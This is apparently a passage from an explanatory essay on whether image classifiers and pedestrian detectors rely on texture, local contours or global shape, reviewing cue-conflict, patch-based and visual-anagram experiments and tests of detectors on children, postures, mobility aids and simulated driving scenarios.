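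Geirhos and colleagues propose that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its success, a rule they adapt from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice on interpreting animal behaviour. They add that networks may still acquire such abilities. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, but finding out what a network uses still takes evidence. Dalal and Triggs could get that evidence by plotting their detector's 3,780 weights as a picture, but the largest RF-DETR model has about 127 million weights spread over many layers, too many to inspect this way. Researchers usually start by showing such a network the picture of the man in the road to find out whether it uses the outline or the pavement.

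## Experiments that alter texture, outline and the arrangement of parts

Shape and texture are usually harder to separate in ordinary photographs than outline and pavement are in the picture of the man in the road. A cat's outline, for example, nearly always comes with fur. Researchers have therefore made images in which shape and texture conflict, or in which one is largely missing.

Most of this work tests classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. In the mid-2010s, researchers had good reason to think that such networks recognise shapes much as people do. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, reported that networks trained only to name objects in photographs become sensitive to the shape features typical of human vision. Their networks could name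 about 40 per cent of objects from black silhouettes, which would be very hard without some information about shape.

### Objects with the wrong texture

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled silhouettes of 40 objects, half animals and half manufactured objects, with the surfaces of other things. For example, they gave a teapot the dimples of a golf ball and a camel the stripes of a zebra. In pilot studies, people named the shapes easily. The researchers then tested VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers. Its first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40 images and the texture for 4. On average, it ranked the correct shape 209th among its 1,000 labels.

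A later paper by the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the result as showing that the networks relied on texture when texture and shape conflicted. The counts support a weaker claim, because VGG-19 usually chose neither the texture label nor the shape label. For an aeroplane covered in otter fur, for example, its top answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". When the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two relevant labels, the texture label was more probable in 23 cases and the shape label in 17.

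The shape label got the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that training may teach a network to discount the texture of a sofa, which can have any upholstery, and the outline of an animal, which changes with its pose. Both texture and outline vary in pedestrians, because clothes differ as much as upholstery does and bodies bend.

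The group then tried images with little or no natural texture. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet, an older network, gave the correct label as its first choice for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site". Both did better on black silhouettes, where VGG-19 had the correct label among its first five choices for 20 of 40. When the researchers coloured the same silhouettes white or red, that number fell to 7 or 9. The network was evidently using contours, as Kubilius and colleagues had found, but a change of colour that would not matter to a person made it much less accurate.

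Baker and colleagues proposed that the networks use local shape and ignore global shape. People recognised a bear silhouette whose outline was mostly straight lines, but VGG-19's answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", all of which have straight edges. To test the idea, the researchers cut up six silhouettes that the network had recognised and rearranged the parts. For five of the six, the correct label was still among VGG-19's top five answers. Ten students who saw the rearranged figures for one second named only 23 per cent of them, against 97 per cent of intact silhouettes. When the researchers instead kept the global shape and altered the local contours, people recognised the figures without difficulty but the network failed to.

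Six images is a very small sample, and rearranging did lower the network's probability for the correct label, which was on average 2.26 times higher beforehand. But a general weakness with odd-looking images would not explain why the two manipulations had opposite effects on people and on the network.

### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They wanted images that looked more natural than silhouettes or line drawings, because networks perform poorly on any image that differs greatly from their training photographs. A failure on a line drawing might therefore have little to do with shape.

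They used a method called style transfer, which takes two measurements with a trained convolutional network. From a photograph of a cat, it records how strongly the filters in a deep layer respond at each position, which preserves the layout of the animal. From a photograph of elephant skin, it records how strongly each pair of filters i and j responds together, added up over every position p:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p),

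where Fᵢ(p) is the response of filter i at position p. Because the sum ignores where each response occurs, moving a wrinkle from the left of the picture to the right hardly changes it. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it roughly matches the cat on the first measurement and the skin on the second. This gives a picture of a cat with an elephant's hide.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images this way, from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. The images covered 16 categories, including cat, bicycle, oven and truck, but no people. One of the networks they tested was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that researchers often use for comparison. It gave the original photograph of the cat a probability of 71 per cent for "tabby cat", and the altered version 64 per cent for "Indian elephant".

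Ten people also took the test. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers calculated the shape bias as

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape is the number of answers that matched the shape and n_texture the number that matched the texture. Answers that matched neither do not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent and ResNet-50 had one of 22.1 per cent. The other three networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent.

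When Shane gave her talk, this was recent and striking evidence for the "textures" in her phrase. Later researchers have found problems with both the images and the score, so the evidence is now weaker.

### Problems with the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the experiment's design. They argue that the textures often kept the colours and some of the contours of their source images. For manufactured objects this was almost unavoidable, because the original researchers had often used pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. An image with a boat's shape and a chair's "texture" therefore contains recognisable parts of a chair.

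They also point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all over the image, so more of the image supported the texture label. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that this matters. They tested 86 networks on versions of the images with the texture removed from the background, and the shape bias rose substantially. The rise was as large as the one other researchers had achieved by retraining networks to rely less on texture.

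Their remaining criticism is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards answering by shape, especially when they were unsure what they were being asked. Burgert and colleagues did not measure this effect, and it seems unlikely to explain most of a gap of 74 percentage points.

The formula causes trouble of its own. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a network that gets the shape right on 8 per cent of images and the texture right on 2 per cent with one that gets 80 and 20 per cent. Both have a shape bias of 0.8, since

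8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8,

although the first network recognises almost nothing. The score can also rise with no improvement in the recognition of shape. If a network goes from 20 per cent shape and 60 per cent texture to 20 per cent of each, its shape bias doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, and all that has happened is that it has become worse at texture.

Kim and colleagues add that the usual scoring ignores most of a network's labels. If a network ranks "rabbit" first among the 1,000 ImageNet labels, followed by "cat" and then "dog", scoring that considers only cats and dogs counts its answer as "cat". Across a range of convolutional networks, average accuracy on the cue-conflict images was 4 per cent for shape and 21 per cent for texture when every label counted, and 20 and 30 per cent with the restricted labels. These averages give the same networks, on the same images, a shape bias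 of 16 per cent with every label and 40 per cent with the restricted labels.

Many of the images are also hard for people to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues had already said in a footnote. Kim and colleagues had 88 people name the shapes and textures. The participants' agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

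Kim and colleagues propose a replacement test with 6,000 new images and separate scores for shape and texture. Each score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels, so a correct first choice counts 1 and a second choice 0.5. On these images an ordinary ResNet-50 showed almost no preference, with 0.49 for texture, compared with 0.77 on the older images. However, they deliberately chose classes with a very distinctive shape or texture, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. The test measures how well networks can use clear examples of each property, which may differ from what networks rely on in an ordinary photograph.

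### Removing one property at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one property of normal photographs, instead of using conflicting images, and calculate what share of its original accuracy the viewer keeps. A viewer that gets 90 per cent of the original photographs right and 45 per cent of the altered ones keeps half of its accuracy.

The experiments weaken texture by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving little weight to neighbours of a very different colour. In the photograph of the woman at the kerb, this would smooth away the weave of her denim jacket but keep the border between the jacket and a pale wall. The experiments disrupt global shape by cutting the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the squares, which leaves large parts such as a head or a wheel mostly intact. Shuffling a 6×6 grid breaks up those parts too, so it also disrupts local shape.

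Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories as before, but this time people chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

| Viewer | Texture weakened | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
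| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 76.1 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 85.9 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was weak, but only 28 per cent after the 6×6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the older experiment made this look like a reliance on texture. CLIP's figures were very close to the human ones in every column.

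People and networks were tested on the same pictures, so it is reasonable to compare them. Comparing one column with another is riskier, because the alterations differed in strength. In a check with almost the same filter settings, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, as the researchers measured it, while the 6×6 shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the shape. The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when about half the texture was removed, and nearly three quarters when more than four fifths of the shape was removed. Removing all the texture might have reduced its accuracy a good deal more. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce each property, and that shuffling adds false edges where the squares meet. Some of the better networks had also been trained on similarly altered pictures, which may have helped them.

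Another limitation is that most of the photographs were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. These probably contain plenty of whatever that network relies on, so its results on them may not hold for a cluttered street in bad light.

In the 3×3 test, people kept 96.5 per cent of their accuracy with the parts in the wrong places, since a shuffled photograph of a cat may still contain most of a cat's face. People can see global shape but didn't need it for this test, and the same could be true of a network that does well on shuffled photographs. To find out whether a network can use global shape, researchers need pictures that nobody could identify without it.

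### Naming objects from small patches

It helps to know first how far a classifier can get with no global shape at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network called BagNet to find out. It examines small square patches of an image one by one and computes how strongly each patch supports each of the 1,000 labels. The score for a label is the average of this support over all the patches:

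score(label) = (1/P) × Σ support(patch, label),

where P is the number of patches. An average is the same in any order, so the network has no information about how distant parts are arranged. Even the gradient detector of 2005 had more, because each of its weights belonged to a fixed place in the window. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give a network of this type more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle does.

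BagNet, using patches of 33×33 pixels from images of 224×224, had the correct label among its top five for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet test images. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 93 per cent. With patches of 17×17 pixels, BagNet scored 80.5 per cent, about as good as AlexNet.

Since each patch contributes separately, Brendel and Bethge could see which ones mattered. BagNet often recognised the tench by fingers against a greenish background, the same cue as in Shane's example. It recognised bridegrooms mainly by the place where a suit meets a neck. ImageNet has very few categories for people, so the bridegroom is about as close as this experiment comes to pedestrians. The border between suit and neck is more a local shape than a texture. A patch of 33×33 pixels can contain a good deal of contour, so BagNet's success does not show that texture alone is enough for recognition.

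It also shows only that ordinary networks could do well on ImageNet if they worked the same way, not that they do. Brendel and Bethge found more direct evidence that the convolutional network VGG-16 works this way. They scrambled images so that the global shape was lost but the local statistics stayed much the same. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found the scrambled images much harder. They also covered several separate parts of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If a network treats distant parts independently, the effect of covering them together equals the sum of the separate effects. This was roughly true of VGG-16 for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks.

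### Rearranged silhouettes

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, also used silhouettes, but only of animals. As Doshi and colleagues describe the method, they made what they called a Frankenstein by cutting a silhouette across the middle, flipping the lower half from side to side and rejoining it. The animal kept nearly all its local contours, but its hind legs might now be under its head. The change confused people but did not disrupt the networks' classifications.

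*DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (AZoLifeSciences, 2022) reports that changes to the networks' design and training meant to make them more like a brain didn't help. The article also quotes James Elder's warning that a traffic-monitoring system limited to fragments could end up "potentially misunderstanding risks to vulnerable road users". His concern is reasonable, but the experiment tested classifiers on animal silhouettes and did not include a traffic system.

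Doshi and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical figure leaves it unchanged, so the test cannot work on an animal seen from the front. Black shapes also show nothing inside the outline, which may hide subtler differences between networks.

### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that requires using the arrangement of parts. The same 16 square pieces can be arranged to make two different pictures, for example a wolf and an elephant, just as the letters of an anagram can spell two words.

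To make a pair, the researchers used a program that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the program calculated a correction that would make the image more like one animal. It then rearranged the image into the second layout and calculated a correction towards the other animal. After undoing the rearrangement, it combined the two corrections and applied them. When the finished image is cut into a 4×4 grid, the pieces form one animal in the first layout and the other in the second. They made 72 pairs from nine animals.

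A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. Random guessing among nine animals gets a given picture right with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. A network that ignores arrangement and uses only the pieces gives both pictures the same answer. If it called everything made from those pieces a wolf, it would score 50 per cent on single pictures but zero on pairs.

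A network might use the new local shapes that appear along the seams between pieces, rather than the overall arrangement. Doshi and colleagues checked for this with BagNets, which can detect patterns across a seam but not across the whole picture. The three BagNet versions solved between one and four of the 72 pairs, so a network that does much better must be using relations over longer distances.

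The scores varied widely. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 16.7 per cent of pairs right. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, got 23.6 per cent. SigLIP, a vision-language model whose image part has the same basic design, got 77.8 per cent. The last two had similar accuracy on ImageNet, at 76.4 per cent for ViT-B/16 and 75.0 per cent for SigLIP, so the difference could not be seen from their ImageNet scores alone. The best of the 86 networks approached the human score.

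DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, got 61.1 per cent, so language isn't necessary, though it may have helped SigLIP. Networks like these also tend to learn from much larger and more varied image collections than ImageNet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one difference in training.

Doshi and colleagues then looked for the mechanism by restricting, one stage at a time, how DINOv2 exchanges information between the patches of its 16×16 grid. When patches could use information only from neighbours one or two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply, especially if the restriction was in the middle of the network. When patches could use only information from further away, the score barely changed. ViT-B/16, which was poor at anagrams, depended much less on distant patches. These results are better evidence than the score alone because they tie DINOv2's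 successes to comparisons between distant patches within the network.

They also measured how similar a network's internal descriptions of different pictures were. This comes close to testing Buckner's condition for abstraction, which here requires the descriptions of two wolves made from different pieces to end up more similar than those of a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. In EVA-CLIP, another vision-language model, which scored 77.8 per cent, pictures with shared pieces had the more similar descriptions in the early layers, but the two wolves did in the later layers. In ResNet-50, pictures with shared pieces had the more similar descriptions in every layer.

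The test is limited to computer-generated paintings of animals in black paint on a grey background, and to the arrangements that the program could produce. It also uses whole objects, so it provides little evidence about whether a network represents how one part relates to another.

### Training networks to use shape

Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the same network trained on the original photographs. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, such as added noise.

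They took this as evidence that the repainted images force a network to combine information over long distances. Results from BagNets supported this, as the accuracy of the version with the smallest patches fell from 70.0 per cent on ordinary ImageNet to 10.0 per cent on the repainted version. But Doshi and colleagues found that training on repainted images made little or no difference to anagram scores, and that a network trained this way often still used small patches rich in texture.

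The two findings are compatible. To classify a repainted photograph, a network may have to use something larger than a tiny patch, such as a whole ear or leg, without having to combine the ears and legs. Even BagNets with 33×33 patches got 48.9 per cent on the repainted images. Kim and colleagues also identified a flaw in the shape-bias formula: a network that has learned to rely less on texture will score higher whether or not it has become better at recognising shapes.

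Training on images with deliberately misleading noise, a common defence against adversarial examples, also raises shape bias on the older images but not anagram scores. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that this training did not make the networks better at using either shape or texture. Mixing pairs of training images or hiding parts of them improved the use of both. Some combination of longer training, stronger regularisation and more varied images did the same for Burgert and colleagues' modern ResNet-50, which kept 62 per cent of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle, up from 28 per cent. Much of the weakness that researchers had attributed to convolutional networks evidently came from their training. However, the small MobileNetV3 stayed heavily dependent on local shape, so design or size may still matter.

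Geirhos and colleagues also ran one experiment on object detection, using a standard image collection whose 20 classes include people. A detector built on an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 70.7 points. One built on a network trained only on repainted images scored 70.6, and one built on a network trained on both repainted and ordinary images, with a final round on ordinary ones, scored 75.1. The researchers attribute the gain to shape, which makes sense because the box around an object follows its outline. But the network trained only on repainted images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, and its detector did no better than the ordinary one, so the greater variety of training images may explain some of the gain.

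### From animals and ovens to pedestrians

Shane's description of the materials was largely right for the standard image classifiers of 2019, which could classify most images from local features and made poor use of global shape. "Lines" has proved more accurate than "textures", because much of the apparent preference for texture was probably a reliance on local contours. The description is out of date for SigLIP and DINOv2, which can recognise an animal by how its parts are arranged even when the parts themselves don't help to identify it.

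Neither conclusion necessarily applies to pedestrian detectors. The cue-conflict test and the anagrams include no category for people, and most of the networks tested were classifiers, which don't have to locate objects. What a network relies on also depends heavily on its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 design relied more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images, and more on colour when trained on medical ones. A detector trained on street scenes could rely on a different mix of cues. The older detectors that researchers were able to inspect relied mainly on the edges of the body, which is some reason to expect pedestrian detectors to use texture less and outline more than classifiers of objects such as cats and ovens do.

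Some recent detectors, such as RF-DETR, which starts from a version of DINOv2, may have inherited a greater sensitivity to how parts are arranged. Training on labelled boxes could preserve or weaken this sensitivity, and none of these experiments tested a fully trained detector.

Using global shape would also give a classifier only part of one of the five abilities, recognising people across changes of appearance. It would not help the classifier tell people from pictures of people. The anagrams don't test for this, since they are all paintings and "wolf" is the correct answer for a painting of a wolf. A detector that is good at global shape might give a higher score to the runner on the poster than to the real child behind the van, whose legs are hidden. It might also give a lower score to a woman in a wheelchair if nearly everyone in its training photographs was standing.

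## Tests of detectors on unfamiliar people, pictures and scenes

Researchers can count how often a detector misses people who look different from most people in its training photographs. They run the detector on recorded street scenes, or run a whole driving system in a simulator, and compare the results for familiar and unfamiliar cases. Most of these tests measure how well a system recognises people when their appearance changes, though a few provide evidence about whether it can tell a person from a picture of one.

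### Counting the people a detector misses

If 200 pedestrians appear in a set of images and a detector finds 170 of them, it has missed 30, so its miss rate is 30/200, or 15 per cent. In general,

miss rate = missed / (found + missed).

A person usually counts as found if the detector's box and the annotator's box overlap by at least 50 per cent, measured as in the box loss.

The result depends on the threshold engineers choose, because they discard every box that scores below it. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 might raise the number of pedestrians found to 184 and cut the miss rate to 8 per cent, but it would also leave more boxes around lamp posts. Many benchmarks therefore measure the miss rate at several levels of false alarms, from one per hundred images to one per image, and take the geometric mean of the results, called the log-average. If the miss rates at three levels are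 40, 20 and 10 per cent, the log-average is the cube root of 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 20 per cent.

### Training in one place and testing in another

A detector can do well on a benchmark by learning features specific to one camera and one city. To check for this, researchers train it on one collection of images and test it on another. In *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (2014), Omran, Hosang and colleagues trained the same design on three collections and tested each version on a fourth. The version trained on INRIA, a small collection with people in cities, on beaches and in mountains, had a log-average miss rate of 56 per cent. The versions trained on two larger but more uniform street collections had rates of 61 and 76 per cent. Omran and colleagues concluded that it is better to train on a few varied pedestrians than on many similar ones.

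Detectors based on neural networks still had the problem. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) compared detectors on the datasets Caltech, recorded from a car in Los Angeles, and CityPersons, recorded in 27 cities in and around Germany. The table gives log-average miss rates in per cent for four of the detectors. CSP and ALFNet were designed to detect pedestrians, and the other two to detect objects in general.

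| Detector | CityPersons, tested on CityPersons | CityPersons, tested on Caltech | Caltech, tested on Caltech | Caltech, tested on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 43.7 |
| ALFNet | 12.0 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 47.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.4 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 40.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 36.5 |

Detectors trained on Caltech did badly on German streets. Caltech has over 13,000 labelled pedestrians, but only 1,273 different people. Adapting a detector specifically to pedestrians could also make it worse on other datasets. One set of adjustments to Faster R-CNN cut its miss rate on CityPersons from 24.1 to 15.4 per cent, but raised it from 17.6 to 21.1 per cent when the detector was tested on Caltech. A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), again found that general detectors usually transfer better than those designed for pedestrians.

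Training on more varied images helped a good deal. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on a mix of surveillance and street images, then on EuroCity, a set of street scenes from 31 European cities. Its miss rate on Caltech fell to 2.5 per cent, lower than any detector they had trained on Caltech itself. They give a human miss rate of 0.88 per cent on the same benchmark.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, trained on CityPersons or COCO, on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity. With a score threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of the people on average. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6 per cent, and the largest version of YOLOv12, a general detector, missed 18.9 per cent. These rates are not comparable with the log-averages above because they use a single fixed threshold. They also include people whom a detector found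 but scored below 0.25. With no threshold, the same YOLOv12 missed only 5.5 per cent, so most of its misses were of this kind.

### Surroundings that help and surroundings that mislead

Some of what a detector learns in one city is about the scene around the person. In 2014 Omran and colleagues found that adding information about the scene lowered miss rates by 3 to 7 percentage points. Researchers had, for example, given detectors the position of the ground, or combined their scores with those of a second detector that looked for two people side by side. These cues are sensible to use because pedestrians stand on the ground and can walk in pairs. But the gain was modest, and Omran and colleagues concluded that most of a detector's quality had to come from elsewhere.

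Surroundings can also cause detectors to make mistakes. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of some photographs and pasted them into others. An elephant pasted into a picture of a room changed the labels a detector gave to objects far from the elephant. A person would find the elephant odd but still recognise the furniture.

Whether the detectors of 2025 and 2026 still do this is an open question. Their designs allow it, because transformers and deep convolutional networks can both combine information from distant parts of an image. More varied training may have weakened the effect, but a good average score on ordinary photographs would not show whether it has, because such photographs rarely contain objects as out of place as an elephant in a room.

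### Children, posture and mobility aids

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on street images in which they had labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of the children and 23.8 per cent of the adults. Better detectors also missed children more often than adults. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 26.1 per cent of children and 5.2 per cent of adults. At night the averages rose to 63.2 per cent for children and 37.7 per cent for adults. The average gap between men and women was only 1.2 percentage points, although it grew to 3.4 points at night, when the detectors missed women more often than men.

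Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults partly because children are small and so take up fewer pixels. They found that the people whom all the detectors missed tended to have small boxes, as children do. A direct test would compare children and adults who appear the same size in the image. For example, a child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall as an adult of 1.76 metres at 32 metres, because 1.1/20 = 1.76/32. If detectors still missed the children more often, the number of pixels would not be the whole explanation.

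Khoshkdahan and colleagues did run such a check for posture. At a threshold of 0.25, their detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight legs close together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from the front, and people crossing the road are usually side-on to the car. Both differences kept the same direction among figures taller than 110 pixels, so small size does not explain them.

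Rarity doesn't explain all of them either. People with straight arms were three times as common in the test images as people with bent arms, yet the detectors missed the straight-armed people 4.9 percentage points more often. I would guess a bent elbow or a stride makes an outline harder to confuse with a post, which would fit the older detectors' reliance on the edges of the body. Faces seem to matter little, since the detectors found people more reliably from behind than from the front.

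Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate most, by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 points for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the head. Some of these misses may result from how detections are scored. Suppose a person is 100 pixels tall and a car hides the lower 55. If the annotator's box covers the whole body and the detector's covers only the visible 45 pixels, the overlap is 0.45 and the person counts as missed, although the detector found her.

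Further training on CityPersons cut the effect of a hidden left ankle on the small YOLOv12 from 32.7 to 20.9 points, though the detector's overall miss rate at that threshold rose slightly. The detector may have learned more about bodies, or only how far down CityPersons' annotators draw their boxes.

These tests mostly leave out people who are lying down or crouching. Khoshkdahan and colleagues put anyone with a knee bent by more than 12 degrees in the same category as people who are walking, which would include someone crouching to tie a shoe. They also leave out boxes less than 60 pixels high, which would exclude many people lying across the road. It therefore remains unclear how often detectors miss someone who has collapsed in the street. The next section covers better tests of unusual clothing, which used real cars on tracks.

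There is less evidence on wheelchair users than on children. CVPR's *AVA* (2023), the announcement of a workshop at a computer-vision conference, noted that people who use mobility aids were mostly absent from the large pedestrian collections. Their absence limits the evidence and may also make detectors do badly with them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *X-World*, had built simulated pedestrians with wheelchairs and canes to help fill the gap. Ohn-Bar (2023), in *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots*, reported that leading models failed on people with mobility aids, and that results on canes in an open competition had reached only 8 per cent. However, a system that misses a cane can still detect the person holding it.

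*From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of road-safety research, explains that canes, pushchairs, umbrellas and boxes change the outline of the body, and that systems often misclassify people with these things or treat them as background. Labelling a wheelchair user "pedestrian" is harmless if the car brakes anyway, but treating her as background could kill her. *PMMA* (2026) compares seven detectors on nine categories of pedestrian, including people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. Its three annotated videos come from a single car park in Montreal, so they cover little of the variety of a street.

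Some people also move in ways that simulator designers and film crews may not think of. DREDF (2022), an American disability-rights organisation, gives the example of a woman who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet. Anybody watching her would recognise a person travelling backwards, but a detector may never have been trained on an image of a wheelchair moving towards the camera with its occupant facing away.

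### Simulated drives with one thing changed

Recorded images contain only what passed the camera, so *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) stages rarer events in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It has 100 pairs of short routes, and the two routes in each pair share the same location and traffic conditions. One presents a situation that the standard simulator provides. The other introduces one of 17 kinds of change missing from the standard simulator, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian.

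The researchers scored complete driving systems by what the car did. They combined a driving score D with the percentage of routes completed successfully, S, in a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2DS / (D + S).

On the familiar routes, a system called TransFuser++ had D = 83.3 and S = 78.5, which gives a combined score of 80.8. On the altered routes, it had D = 75.4 and S = 61.1, which gives 67.5, a fall of 16.5 per cent. The average fall across all seven learned systems was 16.3 per cent. The table shows the four that drove best on the familiar routes.

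| System | What it receives | Familiar routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | object positions from the simulator | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| SimLingo | one camera | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | cameras and a laser distance sensor | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 |

A rule-based program scored 94.6 on the altered routes, which shows that they were still drivable. The researchers had extended the program to handle these situations, and it had access to the simulator's data.

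In one scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead of the car. The score of SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model and can describe what it is doing, fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit somebody in 87 per cent of the drives. It planned to slow down, but its descriptions often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Gerstenecker and colleagues take this as a sign that it had overfitted to the language of its training. It seems to have detected something to follow and described it as the kind of thing it usually followed. However, the familiar route used for comparison had no pedestrians, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from people walking in an odd place and how much from having any people in front of the car.

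The animals give a better comparison, because the familiar route has a pedestrian crossing in the same place. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted more reliably to animals with human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes put a "pedestrian" box around the legs alone. This mistake is useful for braking, but it suggests that a pair of upright legs can be enough for the system to recognise a pedestrian, whatever is on top of them.

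One scenario puts a large wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. All four systems' scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo steered along the printed road and even identified a vehicle in the photograph. All four also failed at a wall that showed only bricks, and PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects instead of an image, so a picture could not have caused its failure. The results therefore don't establish that the systems cannot tell a picture from the real thing. The systems had rarely or never learned to stop and wait at a complete blockage. In a similar scenario with vehicles across the road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle but still planned to drive at full speed.

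A crash in a simulator can therefore come from poor recognition, poor planning or both. Gerstenecker and colleagues also warn that CARLA is only partly realistic, and they do not claim that the scores apply to real roads.

### Pictures of people

*Fail2Drive* includes one direct test of whether a driving system can tell a person from a picture of one. It puts a flat image of a child, at one of two sizes, on an advertisement or a bus stop. The car should drive on as normal. Gerstenecker and colleagues give no separate score for this scenario, which they group with others such as roadworks in other lanes and crowds standing on the pavement. Scores for the group changed little for most systems. TransFuser++'s score fell by 2.2 per cent and SimLingo's by 5.9 per cent.

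Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the detector can tell a person from a picture. A car should also drive past a real child standing still at a bus stop, so it can pass the test by ignoring everything at the roadside. To test for the distinction, researchers would have to put a real child and a printed one in the same place, at the same size and in the same pose, and examine the detector's boxes as well as the car's speed. As with the visual anagrams, a detector should get credit only if it gets both right.

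Ordinary benchmarks are little help, because a box around a poster counts, if it counts at all, as one more false alarm among the lamp posts. Different depictions would also need different tests. A laser sensor can dismiss a poster because it is flat, with no notion of what a picture is, but it would register a statue as a solid object of human size. Stillness gives away the statue and the poster, though not a reflection in a shop window or a film on an advertising screen. A detector that rejected all four would be hard to explain by any single cue. (People can also design patterns that deliberately deceive detectors, but these exploit weaknesses of particular networks and are a poor guide to how they treat everyday pictures.)

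### Interpreting a failure

None of these failures proves that a system has no concept of a human. People also misjudge things they cannot see clearly, and even their error rate on Caltech, though very low, was not zero. Training on more varied images reduced Cascade R-CNN's misses on Caltech, but nobody had taught it what a human is. As the argument from training implies, the new images may only have ruled out some bad rules.

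If poor visibility causes a detector's mistakes, they should become rarer as figures get larger and better lit, and people who see the same images only briefly should make many of the same mistakes. If a detector misses a large, well-lit woman because she is sitting down, the problem is something other than visibility. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found effects of posture among larger figures, which suggests that visibility does not explain every error, but the effects were modest and the study had no human participants for comparison.

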